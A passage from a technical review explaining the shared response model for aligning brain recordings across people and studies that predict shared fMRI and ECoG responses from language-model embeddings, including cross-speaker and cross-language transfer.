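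Usually there are many more time points than people. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues used, 18 people listened to an audio version of *Forrest Gump*, and each person was measured 3,599 times. All of a person's measurements help determine that person's map, but only 18 measurements, one from each person, help determine the shared response at any one moment. The shared response is therefore less certain than the maps.

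For this reason, Chen and colleagues also developed a probabilistic version, which is now standard. It treats the shared response at each moment as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates a separate noise level for each person. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the shared response from the current maps and noise levels, uses that estimate to update them, and repeats the two steps.

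Anderson, Capotă and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Factor Analysis on Thousand-Subject Neuroimaging Datasets*, rewrote the estimate of the shared response in a form that is much faster to compute. With a single shared time course of variance *σ*², it simplifies to

*ŝ*ₜ = Σᵢ (*w*ᵢᵀ*x*ᵢₜ / *ρ*ᵢ²) ÷ (1/*σ*² + Σᵢ 1/*ρ*ᵢ²)

Here *w*ᵢᵀ*x*ᵢₜ is person *i*'s projected activity at time *t*, and *ρ*ᵢ² is that person's noise variance. The estimate is a weighted average in which someone with four times the noise variance gets a quarter of the weight. The term 1/*σ*² pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few people or their recordings are noisy. In simulations by Richard and Thirion, the probabilistic version recovered the true time courses much better than the simple one. It also did better when Chen and colleagues matched film segments between people.

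### How many time courses to use

The best *k* is a compromise. A small value excludes more noise, but it also excludes shared responses that explain little of the variance.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 813 voxels in the posterior medial cortex of 16 people who had watched *Sherlock*. They divided the participants into two groups and measured how similar the groups' average activity patterns were at each moment. Without alignment or blurring, the correlation was 0.26. SRM with *k* = 813, which doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, did as well as blurring with a 6 mm filter. With *k* = 50, the correlation was a third higher than with blurring.

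Such correlations tend to rise as *k* falls even without real alignment, so they are a poor guide to the best value. Choosing *k* by how well the model performs a task on new data, such as matching segments, is safer. With ECoG, the number of electrodes also limits *k*. Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues applied SRM to eight patients in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment with large language models*, and used five time courses because one patient had only eight electrodes.

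### New people and new recordings

To add a person to an existing model, researchers hold *S* fixed and carry out step 3 for that person, which leaves everyone else's map unchanged. For person 3 in the example, the table *X*₃*S*ᵀ has the rows (4/√2, 4/√2) and (4/√2, −4/√2), and dividing by 4 gives the correct weights. The new person must have heard the same story as the others, because the method pairs each moment of their recording with the same moment in *S*.

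Once researchers have a map for each person, they can reuse the maps when the same people listen to a new story. They project each person's new recording with that person's map, then average the projections to get the shared response to the new story. This assumes that a person's functional topography stays the same from one story to the next. Researchers can also translate person *j*'s recording into person *i*'s voxels by applying the two people's maps in succession, *W*ᵢ*W*ⱼᵀ*X*ⱼ.

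Chen and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting maps to responses to *Raiders* and applying them to responses to still pictures. A classifier trained on other people's projected data identified the category of a picture slightly more accurately than one trained on the person's own data. Kumar, Anderson and colleagues explain in *BrainIAK* that this can happen because the shared space filters out noise and because a group provides more training data than any individual can.

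Researchers can also subtract the shared response to study what remains. Chen and colleagues did this with 40 people who had heard a story after one of two introductions, as in the Salinger experiment. A classifier using the original recordings identified which introduction a person had heard with 72 per cent accuracy. The team then removed the response that all the participants shared and used SRM again to find what each group's members still shared. Accuracy rose to 82 per cent with both steps but did not improve with either one alone. The team tried several values of *k* for both steps, so 82 per cent may be somewhat too high. Still, the improvement suggests that *E*ᵢ contains both noise and responses that some of the participants share.

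### Identifying segments of a story

Researchers usually test whether an alignment works by matching segments. Chen and colleagues set one person aside and fit SRM to everyone else's responses to the first half of a recording. They then calculated the remaining person's map from the same half, keeping *S* fixed, and projected everyone's responses to the second half into the shared space.

They then take 18 seconds of the remaining person's projected activity, which is nine measurements of each of the *k* time courses, and correlate it with the others' average activity in every 18-second window. The identification is correct if the most correlated window covers the same words. Windows that partly overlap with the correct one do not count. They repeat the test for other segments and people, and then swap the two halves.

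This test is stricter than the one Haxby and colleagues used in 2011, in which the tested person's data also helped determine the common space. SRM identified more segments correctly than anatomical alignment, PCA or hyperalignment did in all three datasets Chen and colleagues tried, including the *Forrest Gump* recordings.

Accuracy on this test is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same data, because it depends on the length of the segments and the number of alternatives. There were more than 1,000 alternatives in the *Raiders* experiment but only about 27 in some of the story experiments below. Like a high intersubject correlation, high accuracy does not show which features of the story an area responds to, since even the loudness of the speaker's voice can help to distinguish segments.

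### Aligning people who heard different stories

Basic SRM cannot combine data from people who heard different stories, because their time points do not correspond. Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging shared connectivity to aggregate heterogeneous datasets into a common response space*, got around this by aligning patterns of connectivity instead of time courses. Their recordings covered 149 people and ten stories, and were made over about seven years on two scanners.

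The team divided the cortex into 360 areas. For each listener, they correlated the activity over time of each voxel in the region they wanted to align with the activity of each of the 360 areas, averaged across the other people who heard the same story. This gave every voxel a profile of 360 numbers, whatever the length of the story. They then fitted SRM to these profiles, using the 360 areas in place of time points, and used each person's map to project that person's ordinary recording into the shared space.

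The 360 areas can help to align single voxels even though they are themselves aligned only by anatomy. Each area is large enough that small misalignments matter little, and neighbouring voxels can still differ in which distant areas they are connected to. The idea comes from hyperalignment, and *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* uses the same equation to align responses and connectivity.

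Nastase and colleagues fitted the maps on the first half of each story and identified 15-second segments from the second half. In the auditory association cortex, which surrounds the early auditory areas, average accuracy over the ten stories was as follows:

| Alignment | Segments identified |
|---|---|
| Anatomy only | 40.3% |
| Connectivity SRM, fitted to each story separately | 58.1% |
| Ordinary SRM, fitted to each story separately | 59.8% |
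| Connectivity SRM, fitted to all stories together | 63.7% |

Within a single story, aligning brains by connectivity worked about as well as aligning them by time courses, and combining the stories improved the results slightly. Part of this improvement came from two stories with poor sound quality, whose listeners had also heard better recordings.

The team also built a shared space without the four most recent datasets, then added the listeners from two of them. Accuracy for these listeners rose from 39.0 to 65.3 per cent, even though the team had scanned them on a different machine. The team still had to use the first half of each listener's own story to fit that listener's map. This is good evidence that the maps reflect stable features of people's brains and not just one story.

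The benefit varied between regions. For the same two stories, this time with a space fitted to all the datasets, the results with the best of three values of *k* were:

| Region | Anatomy only | Connectivity SRM | Best *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | 35.3% | 42.5% | 10 |
| Auditory association cortex | 39.0% | 70.2% | 50 |
| Temporo-parieto-occipital junction | 22.9% | 48.5% | 100 |
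| Posterior medial cortex | 16.1% | 21.9% | 50 |

Chance was about 4 per cent. Nastase and colleagues suggest that the posterior medial cortex may have coarser patterns, which anatomical alignment already matches fairly well. They also suggest that the early auditory cortex may have less informative connections with the rest of the brain.

The team compared SRM with PCA to check that the improvement did not come simply from using fewer dimensions. PCA reduces the data by the same amount but gives everyone the same map. With *k* = 100 in the auditory association cortex, 79 of the SRM time courses had an intersubject correlation above 0.1, compared with 21 for PCA. The shared response in this region thus consists of many largely separate components rather than a single rise and fall in activity. Most of these components may be weak, however, because with 40 listeners, a leave-one-out correlation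 of 0.1 means that people share only about 2 per cent of the variance.

Connectivity SRM needs several listeners for every story, because its profiles compare each person with the others. Stories with more listeners have more influence on the shared space. All ten datasets came from people listening to stories, so the results do not show that the method could combine data from, for example, listening and conversation.

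### Where alignment goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to test an alignment on the data used to fit it. For example, two recordings of 1,000 voxels and 100 time points might contain only noise. With so many voxels, each person's patterns at different moments are almost at right angles to one another. A rotation can then align the two sets so closely that they correlate at more than 0.95, but it would be useless on new data. Researchers avoid this by fitting the maps without the held-out data and refitting them each time they hold out a different part. Holding out half of a story is still a fairly easy test, because both halves have the same speaker and characters.

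A very small *k* can also make an alignment look better than it is. Nastase and colleagues point out that a method could assign everyone the same unchanging pattern. The patterns would then match perfectly across people but contain no information about the story. Segment identification would reveal this because all the segments would look alike. Reducing the number of dimensions also changes the distances between a person's activity patterns, whereas a full rotation preserves them.

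Maps fitted to a narrow range of stimuli may not work for other stimuli. When Haxby and colleagues aligned ten of their participants using still pictures of seven kinds of faces and objects, they identified segments of *Raiders* with 17.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.8 per cent when they used the film for the alignment. Language studies could have the same problem if the maps are fitted to a short story about one subject.

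Participants with stronger recordings can have too much influence. In the simple version of SRM, *S* is an unweighted average, and an orthonormal map cannot scale a recording down. If one of three people has signals three times as strong as the others', that person supplies three fifths of *S*. The probabilistic version gives less weight to noisy recordings, but this can overcorrect. If someone's recording is twice as strong throughout, noise included, the estimated noise variance is about four times as high, and the person contributes roughly half as much as each of the others. Standardising the recordings beforehand reduces both problems. Another option is to include a scale factor for each person, as *Through their eyes* does with the Procrustes transformation.

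SRM can also obscure where in the brain a response occurs, because each shared time course may draw on voxels from anywhere in the region. *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) therefore fits a separate model in each of many small neighbourhoods across the brain. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* instead uses anatomical information to help estimate the rotation, which also gives the alignment a unique solution.

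Finally, the model assumes that its maps are orthonormal. Chen and colleagues call orthonormal maps "a computational tool" and say there is generally no reason to expect the brain's main response patterns to be at right angles. In their later review *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) report that relaxing this requirement slightly improved classification between people, though methods that mostly preserve the distances between patterns tended to generalise better. The requirement is therefore a useful safeguard against fitting noise, but its usefulness does not establish which maps between brains are justified.

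The maps are also linear, so they can only add signals in different proportions. Suppose a fourth listener has a voxel that responds to the combination of dialogue and place, with activity *s*₁ × *s*₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1). This activity depends entirely on the two shared signals, but it is uncorrelated with both, so no weighted sum of *s*₁ and *s*₂ can reproduce it. SRM would assign it to *E*ᵢ, together with the noise.

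## Predicting shared brain responses from a language model

SRM splits each person's recording into a part that follows the shared time courses and a remainder. If language models capture how people in general respond to a story, the models should predict the shared part better than the whole recording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ECoG recordings of eight patients listening to the podcast Goldstein and colleagues had used.

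### The podcast in a shared space

The podcast, a story from the radio programme *This American Life*, contains 5,013 words. The team ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each embedding. They took each word's embedding from the last layer and used PCA to compress it to 50 features. The patients had 1,150 electrodes in total, and the team analysed 184 of them.

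No two patients had electrodes in the same places, so SRM matched the patients by what they had heard. At each of 161 lags around the start of a word, each patient's data formed a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each word. The team fitted SRM with *k* = 5 to nine tenths of the podcast, projected each patient's activity into the shared space and averaged the eight projections. They then fitted a regression to predict the five averaged series from the embeddings. They tested the SRM maps and the regression together on the remaining tenth, and repeated the procedure until each tenth had been held out once.

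Averaged over the five series, the correlation between predicted and actual activity peaked at 0.405 about 200 milliseconds after a word began. For single electrodes, the average peak was 0.188. When the team shuffled the embeddings across words, the correlation in the shared space dropped to about zero.

Some of the difference between 0.405 and 0.188 must come from averaging, which leaves less noise in the target. The team therefore compared SRM with PCA, which they used to reduce the pooled data from all 184 electrodes to the same number of series, five. PCA can also pick out noise that many electrodes in one patient share. GPT-2 XL predicted the SRM series significantly better than the PCA series, so SRM also helps by selecting responses that people share.

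To find out what kind of information the shared series contain, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried to predict them from speech sounds and from grammar (parts of speech and the relations between words). The embeddings predicted all five series better than either set of features did. But embeddings also contain considerable grammatical information, so this result does not show that the shared series reflect only the meaning of the story.

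### What the 37 per cent improvement means

The team next returned to the individual electrodes. They projected each patient's recording into the shared space and then back to the electrodes:

reconstructed recording = *WW*ᵀ*X*

This removes everything outside the five shared directions. For the patient with the most electrodes (43), it removes 38 of the 43 dimensions. The average peak correlation rose 37 per cent, from 0.188 to 0.257. The rise was significant at 131 of the 184 electrodes and largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus.

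It would be easy to conclude that GPT-2 XL predicts brain activity 37 per cent better after alignment. However, the team compared the new predictions with the reconstructed recordings, not with the original ones. Suppose that the reconstruction removes only activity that is unrelated to the prediction, and that a fraction *v* of the electrode's variance remains. The prediction's covariance with the recording stays the same, while the recording's standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √*v*:

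new correlation = 0.188 ÷ √*v*

With *v* = 0.535, the new correlation is 0.257. Removing a little under half of the variance could therefore produce the entire improvement without any change in the predictions.

In practice, the predictions also change. The team used ordinary least squares, so fitting the regression to reconstructed recordings gives the same predictions as fitting it to the originals and then multiplying the predictions by *WW*ᵀ. Each electrode's new prediction is a weighted sum of the old predictions for all of that patient's electrodes. It may well be more accurate, because errors in the separate regressions partly cancel, but testing this requires comparing it with the original recording. Reconstructing each patient's recordings from five of that patient's own principal components would also help. This would remove noise without using anyone else's data, and so would show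 how much of the improvement depends on responses that people share.

In *From Anatomical Alignment to Shared Responses*, Wang, Ma and Fong (2026) fitted SRM separately in each of 17 cortical networks, using fMRI recordings of 25 people who had heard the same story. GPT-2 XL predicted the reconstructed responses better than the anatomically aligned ones. The highest correlation was 0.18, in a temporo-parietal network with embeddings from layer 40. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be specific to ECoG or to a few chosen electrodes, but here too the model was predicting different data before and after SRM.

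### Predicting a person the model was not fitted to

Researchers usually fit a separate encoding model for each electrode and never test it on another person, but a shared space allows them to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set one patient aside and fitted both SRM and the regression to the other seven. They then calculated the remaining patient's map and tested the predictions on a part of the podcast they had not used for the fitting or the map. The regression from embeddings to brain activity used no data from the person it was tested on, although the map required about 27 minutes of data from that person listening to the same podcast.

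In the shared space, the predictions were about as accurate as those of encoding models fitted to individual patients, and significantly more accurate than those made with PCA. At the electrodes, they were significantly more accurate than those of the patient's own encoding model, but this comparison favours SRM because its target was again the reconstructed recording.

The team also tested the alignment without a language model. They matched 40-word segments of the podcast between patients and identified 93 per cent correctly with SRM, compared with 37 per cent with PCA and 1.6 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy can be this high even if the response to each word is weak, because each segment combines the evidence from 40 words.

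Predicting a patient's activity word by word from other people's brain responses is a harder test. The team averaged seven patients' responses to the held-out tenth in the shared space, then used the eighth patient's map to turn this average into a prediction for each of that patient's electrodes. The correlation between the predictions and the original recordings averaged 0.284 and ranged from 0.216 to 0.368 across patients.

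One patient's 15 electrodes were all in the right hemisphere, whereas most of the other patients' electrodes were in the left. The correlation for this patient was 0.336, and it was still 0.305 after the team excluded the other patients' 19 right-hemisphere electrodes. Much of what the left hemispheres shared was therefore also present in this patient's right hemisphere. With only one such patient, it is hard to say how general this result is.

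### Comparing the model with other listeners

The four correlations have different predictors and different targets:

| Predicted from | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Shared series, averaged over eight people | 0.405 |
| GPT-2 XL | Each person's reconstructed recordings | 0.257 |
| GPT-2 XL | Each person's original recordings | 0.188 |
| Seven other people | Each person's original recordings | 0.284 |

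Only the last two figures have the same target. Their ratio is 0.66, so GPT-2 XL reaches about two thirds of the correlation that other listeners reach, or 44 per cent in terms of variance. This is a useful first estimate of how close the model comes, but the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Some of the differences favor the model. Its correlation of 0.188 is the highest across 161 lags. In a June 2024 version of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported a correlation between people of 0.25, measured at word onset. If the published 0.284 was also measured at word onset, it comes from a single lag, about 200 milliseconds before the model's best. The averaged recordings of seven people also still contain noise, and predictions from them can use only five shared series. A larger group with more shared series would probably predict the eighth patient better, which would lower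 the ratio.

Other differences put the model at a disadvantage. The team used its last layer, although they found that intermediate layers predicted brain activity better. GPT-2 XL also received only the transcript, while the other patients had heard the speakers' voices. If an electrode responds to loudness or intonation, the other patients' brain activity can predict that response directly, but the model can predict it only to the extent that the words indicate how they were spoken.

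The ratio also doesn't show that the model predicts two thirds of the activity that other listeners' responses predict. Two predictors can both correlate with a recording while capturing partly different things in it. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to test how much the model adds to a prediction based on the other listeners' responses.

### The choice of electrodes and the number of shared series

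The team kept only the electrodes whose activity the GloVe embeddings significantly predicted, which left 16 per cent. This is a common way to find electrodes that respond to language, and using GloVe avoids directly favouring GPT-2 XL in the selection. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* describes the same step for the same podcast, which left 160 electrodes in eight patients.

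The two kinds of embedding are nevertheless similar in many ways, so if GloVe predicts an electrode well, GPT-2 XL probably does too. The selection also excludes electrodes where all the patients respond alike to something that can't be inferred from the words. Both effects probably raise the model's score relative to that of other listeners. But they cannot easily explain why SRM did better than PCA, since the team used the same 184 electrodes for both.

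Different selection rules keep very different numbers of electrodes from recordings of the same podcast. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, kept 1,200 of 1,330 electrodes in nine patients by accepting any electrode that at least one layer of one model predicted significantly. Using GloVe alone would have kept 381. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reports that, averaged over the podcast's listeners, language-model features did not improve on a stricter baseline of nuisance variables; the change in correlation was −0.014, with a margin of error that included zero. An average like this can hide real effects at some electrodes, but it gives reason not to treat scores from 184 selected electrodes as typical of the whole recording.

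The team chose *k* = 5 because one patient had only eight electrodes. When they repeated the analysis with the three patients who had the most electrodes, average accuracy stayed stable at higher values of *k*, and more of the shared series correlated moderately with the model's predictions. Five is therefore not an estimate of how many separate responses people share.

### How much of an embedding the predictions need

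SRM finds a few directions in brain activity that people have in common. Paris and Finn looked for the corresponding directions in the embeddings. A standard encoding model for GPT-2 XL has 1,600 weights for every electrode, and the weights for one electrode place no limits on those for another. Reduced-rank regression requires all the electrodes to use the same few weighted sums of the embedding. Paris and Finn calculated these sums as follows:

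1. Fit an ordinary ridge regression from the embeddings to all electrodes and lags.
2. Find the main patterns in the activity that this regression predicts.
3. Work out which directions in the embedding produce the first *r* of these patterns.
4. Discard the rest of the embedding, fit a new regression and test it on held-out data.

They applied this method to the podcast, to recordings from electrodes inside the brains of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and to fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. Across five trained language models and an untrained one, they needed only 1 to 3 per cent of an embedding's dimensions to match the accuracy of the full embedding. For the podcast, they needed 20 dimensions on average.

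PCA usually needed hundreds of dimensions to do as well, so the directions in which embeddings vary most are not the ones that best predict brain activity. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with other listeners, they used PCA to reduce its embeddings to 50 features, which may have discarded some of the information that predicts brain activity. If so, the model could have scored higher than 0.188.

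The exact number of dimensions depends on what counts as full accuracy. Paris and Finn required 99 per cent of the best performance at several points in the distribution of electrodes or voxels, from poorly predicted to well predicted. They left out points where the best correlation was 0.005 or lower. Including these would have raised the estimate by about 1,000 dimensions for some layers, because the curves at those points are mostly noise.

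They then tested whether the same directions work for other people. They left one participant's data out when finding the directions, then used it only to fit the final regression. For the podcast and the fMRI stories, these directions worked about as well as directions found with the participant's data included. The difference was larger for *Cars 2*, which had data from only two other people. People therefore seem to share the features of language that drive their responses, although the map from those features to electrodes or voxels must be fitted separately for each person.

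Directions from one dataset worked less well in another, though still better than PCA. Part of the loss probably occurs because different stories use different parts of the embedding space. The recording method also seems to matter. Paris and Finn measured which linguistic features were easier to read out from the brain-predictive directions than from the same number of principal components. The results were similar for the podcast and *Cars 2* (*r* = 0.70), but the podcast results were almost uncorrelated with those for fMRI (*r* = −0.11).

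Two of Paris and Finn's findings make it hard to treat the small number of dimensions as a fact about language. The untrained model's embeddings, which contain nothing learned from text, showed the same pattern. The loudness of the speech was also easier to decode from the brain-predictive directions than from the principal components, although the models had never received any sound. Presumably the regression picked out properties of words that tend to accompany louder speech. Paris and Finn leave open whether the recordings are too coarse to reveal more dimensions or the embeddings lack some of what the brain represents.

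*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes a core set of model features that predict brain responses in most people. Other features are shared less widely, and many predict responses in only one or a few people.

### Training models on several people's brain recordings

Unlike the work described so far, brain-tuning adjusts the language model's own weights so that it predicts brain recordings better. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, brain-tuned Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, two networks that had learned from audio by filling in masked stretches of speech. They trained each network on the combined fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to 84 stories, about 16 hours in total. From each ten-second clip of audio, the network predicted one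 fMRI measurement, first for one listener and then for the next, with the same output layer for all three.

Moussa and Toneva then fitted ordinary encoding models for people whose recordings were not used in the tuning. With the tuned networks, they needed about a fifth of the data to match the original network's best score. Networks tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as those tuned on three. With all the data, normalised brain scores were up to 50 per cent higher than before tuning. Training the network for longer on the audio of the stories brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the brain recordings.

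The networks must therefore have learned something that the three listeners had in common with other people. A small shared space may not be the best way to extract it. Tuning worked less well when Moussa and Toneva aligned the three listeners with SRM instead of by anatomy, possibly because SRM had reduced the number of dimensions.

Moussa and Toneva's later model, RABBiT (2026), gives each brain region a shared component and a smaller individual one. SRM, by contrast, leaves individual responses in *E*ᵢ with the noise. They trained RABBiT on recordings of six people watching the television series *Friends* and tested it on recordings of 324 others listening to stories. It predicted the average response of each new group without any data from its members, and more accurately than a much larger model did. Like the 0.405 in the podcast study, this accuracy is for a group average, not one person's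 recording. With ten minutes of data from a new listener, RABBiT also predicted that person's responses better than a ridge regression fitted to the same ten minutes. The gain was largest in higher-level language areas, where people differ most.

GPT-2 XL learned only from text, so its score is evidence about how far learning to predict words produces representations like the brain's. But a brain-tuned model has learned directly from brain responses, so its success with new people is mainly evidence about what their brains share with those used in training.

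Some of that shared information carries over to a different recording method. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, tuned a speech network on one person's fMRI recordings at a time, then used it to predict the ECoG recordings of the nine podcast listeners. Predictions improved in the auditory cortex and the language network, even for fluctuations too fast for fMRI to measure. The improvement was small, with the power of the prediction error falling by 1.2 per cent for slow fluctuations and 0.6 per cent for faster ones. Quirks of the original scans cannot explain it, because the people, stories and equipment were all new. The largest gains were in the auditory cortex, which suggests that much of what carried over concerns the sound of speech.

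## What is shared across speakers, listeners, languages and networks

To narrow down what a shared response represents, researchers fit an encoding model's regression weights to one group's recordings and test them on another group's without refitting. If the model still works after the people, the task or the language has changed, it must rely on something the two sets of recordings have in common. How much this reveals depends on what else stayed the same. Two people in a conversation hear the same words at the same moments, so what they share could be a response to sound. People who listen to a story and people who listen to its translation hear different words, but the same events still happen at the same points in the story.

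### From the speaker's brain to the listener's

In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (2023), Zada, Goldstein and colleagues used ECoG to record five pairs of epilepsy patients in unscripted, face-to-face conversations. They ran each transcript through GPT-2 and fitted separate regressions for speaking and listening to predict brain activity at lags from four seconds before each word to four seconds after. The predictions were most accurate about 300 milliseconds before a word began when patients were speaking, and about 250 milliseconds after it began when they were listening.

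The team then used the speaker's regression to predict the listener's activity. For each pair of lags *a* and *b*, they calculated this correlation over held-out words:

*r*(*x* · *w*ₛ(*a*), *y*ₗ(*b*))

Here *x* is a word's embedding, *w*ₛ(*a*) is the weights fitted to the speaker's activity at lag *a*, and *y*ₗ(*b*) is the listener's activity at lag *b*. The correlation was highest between the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before the word and the listener's about 125 milliseconds after it. Whatever the regression picked up in the speaker's brain therefore appeared in the listener's roughly half a second later.

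Correlating the two brains' activity directly, without a language model, also showed the speaker's activity preceding the listener's. But that correlation was high over a wide range of lags, because neighbouring words, gestures, facial expressions and background noise all contribute to it. The encoding model leaves out influences that are not reflected in the transcript, and its correlations were specific to the moment of each word.

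Embeddings that ignored context gave significantly weaker results, an untrained GPT-2 captured only a small part of the effect, and random numbers captured almost nothing. The team had chosen the electrodes using the context-free embeddings, so the selection did not favour the contextual ones.

The exact lags are less certain than the order. Schönmann and colleagues showed that a word's embedding can also "predict" what came before the word, which could have inflated the 425-millisecond estimate. It is harder to see how this could put the speaker ahead of the listener, since both experience the words in the same order. We would expect the speaker to come first anyway, because a speaker has to prepare a word before anyone can hear it, so the more interesting result is that weights fitted to one brain work in the other.

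Those weights could still reflect sound. An embedding identifies a word, and the word largely determines how the speaker's mouth moves and what the listener hears. The speaker's motor cortex was among the areas most strongly coupled to the listener's brain. The advantage of contextual embeddings is evidence against an explanation based on sound alone, but it is not decisive, because people tend to shorten words that the context makes predictable, so context affects sound too. Zada and colleagues also averaged the predictions over the speaker's electrodes and the activity over the listener's, so their main correlation concerns the overall level of activity in each brain, not its pattern.

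The relation between the speaker's and the listener's weights did not carry over from one conversation to another. Each pair seemed to use its own part of the embedding space, perhaps because the pairs talked about different things.

### Speaking, listening and following a story

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these doubts in a later fMRI study, *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*. They scanned both members of 30 pairs simultaneously while the pairs discussed ten topics. Their regressions included word rate, the acoustic spectrum and the articulation of speech sounds alongside GPT-2's embeddings. This reduced the chance that the embeddings predicted brain activity only because they tracked these simpler features.

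The team fitted two versions of the regression for each person, one with separate weights for speaking and listening and one with a single set for both. If an area represented words differently in the two roles, the single set would fail there. The single set recovered much of the separate sets' accuracy in all 11 regions the team examined. It recovered more than half even in early auditory cortex and the sensory and motor cortex, where speaking and listening differ most.

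The same people had also listened to a 13-minute story in another session. A regression fitted only to data from the story significantly predicted their brain activity in conversation, more accurately while they listened than while they spoke. The weights therefore cannot depend entirely on one topic or one speaker's voice. But fitting the regression to conversations instead raised average accuracy by 41 per cent for listening and 49 per cent for speaking. The story-based regression still did worse when both were fitted to the same amount of data. The story-based regression transferred better to temporal areas than to the inferior and middle frontal gyri.

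The coupling between people extended beyond the language network into areas associated with social cognition. fMRI is too slow to confirm that the speaker's brain activity precedes the listener's by half a second, so the evidence for this order still comes from five pairs of patients.

### One story in three languages

Honey and colleagues compared Russian and English speakers, which removed most of the similarity in sound, but their comparison could not identify what the shared responses represent. Zada and colleagues used language models to compare listeners across languages. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for more than an hour and a half: 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin Chinese and 28 in French. For each language, they used a separate version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, trained only on text in that language.

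The team first tested whether the three models resemble one another. They matched 1,649 sentences across the translations, found the rotation that best aligned two models' embeddings on half of the sentences, and applied it to the rest. This is the Procrustes method used in hyperalignment, applied to language models instead of brains. Measured against untrained models, the correlation rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. Models trained without translations had therefore learned to arrange sentences in partly similar ways, although the correlations are small.

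For the brain comparison, the team fitted a regression to each person's responses to eight of the book's nine parts and predicted the responses to the ninth. They compared the predictions for an English speaker with the average response of the French or Chinese speakers. The narrators read at different speeds, so the team averaged brain activity within each sentence to give all three groups the same number of data points.

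The predictions transferred in temporal, frontal and parietal language areas and in the posterior medial cortex. They were slightly less accurate than predictions within a language, with significant differences in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus. The map of accuracy across the brain correlated at 0.974 with the map for predictions within a language. This correlation measures how similar the spatial patterns were, not the overall level of accuracy, so it would be perfect even if every score had fallen by half.

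Writing the test as an equation exposes its main weakness:

*r*(*X*ₑ*w*ₑ, *y*_F)

*X*ₑ contains the English embeddings, *w*ₑ the weights fitted to an English speaker's brain, and *y*_F the French speakers' average response. None of these terms contains the French text. Any feature that the English embeddings encode, and that follows the same course through the book in French, can produce a correlation. For example, long sentences usually have long translations, and dialogue is still dialogue in French. The test is in effect an intersubject correlation limited to what the language model can predict from the text, including responses to anything that tends to accompany the text. As Zada and colleagues acknowledge, the book also makes a correlation easier to find, because its language is simple and professional translators had worked to preserve its meaning.

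The team also translated the English text into 55 more languages, ran every version through a single multilingual BERT, and fed each set of embeddings to the regressions they had already fitted. Languages with embeddings closer to the English ones predicted English speakers' brain responses better (*r* = 0.869). The same held for French (*r* = 0.786), but Chinese showed no clear pattern. Because the regression weights stayed fixed, embeddings close to the English ones were bound to give similar predictions, so the correlations mostly describe the multilingual model rather than how similar the languages are in the brain.

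### Twenty-one languages

A multilingual model makes a more demanding test possible, because it represents many languages in one space. Researchers can fit the weights in some languages and then apply them to embeddings of a text in a language they left out:

*r*(*X*_new*w*_others, *y*_new)

The calculation uses the new text, so that text does not need to match the old one in plot or timing. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to languages from seven families. Veerakone (2026) reports in *Many languages, one common neural code* that the work appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026.

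In the first of two experiments, the team used existing fMRI recordings of people listening to a short passage in their native language, which was one of 12. They averaged the language network's activity over voxels, areas and participants to get one time course per language. Embeddings from all 20 multilingual models they tried predicted responses above chance, both within a language and when the team fitted the regression to 11 languages and tested it on the twelfth.

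In the second experiment, the team recorded speakers of nine more languages and predicted their responses using regressions fitted to earlier data, including three English datasets in which people had read or heard either separate sentences or stories. These regressions also transferred to the new languages. A match between two versions of a story cannot explain why responses to written English sentences help predict responses to a spoken passage in another language. This is the best evidence so far that people share more than their responses to a particular plot.

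The samples were small, with 24 participants in the first experiment and 27 in the second, or two or three people per language, according to an abstract of the preprint on Lifeboat. The preprint reported average correlations of 0.35 in the left-hemisphere language areas and 0.34 in their right-hemisphere counterparts. These look high compared with the scores for single electrodes in the podcast studies, partly because the target is an average. The two hemispheres scored almost the same, which is odd if the result depends on a network that lies mainly on the left.

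de Varda and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the common component concerns meaning:

- Transfer worked best with models that gave a sentence and its translation similar embeddings.
- Word length and word frequency could not account for it.
- The team found no sign that languages with similar grammar or sound systems transferred better to one another.

The third is less persuasive than the first two because, with about a dozen languages, only a strong relationship would have been visible. The controls still leave other possibilities, such as responses to the ends of clauses, which an embedding may well reveal in any language. *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, a later version of the preprint, says that the component "appears to be related to a shared meaning space".

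A detailed review of the first version, in *Open reviews* (2025), praised the result but raised several problems with the analysis, including two choices that make a common component easier to find. The team had excluded participants whose responses did not correlate positively with those of others who heard the same language. About a third of the correlations were negative. The team had also located everyone's language network with an English task, which may favour voxels that respond similarly to different languages.

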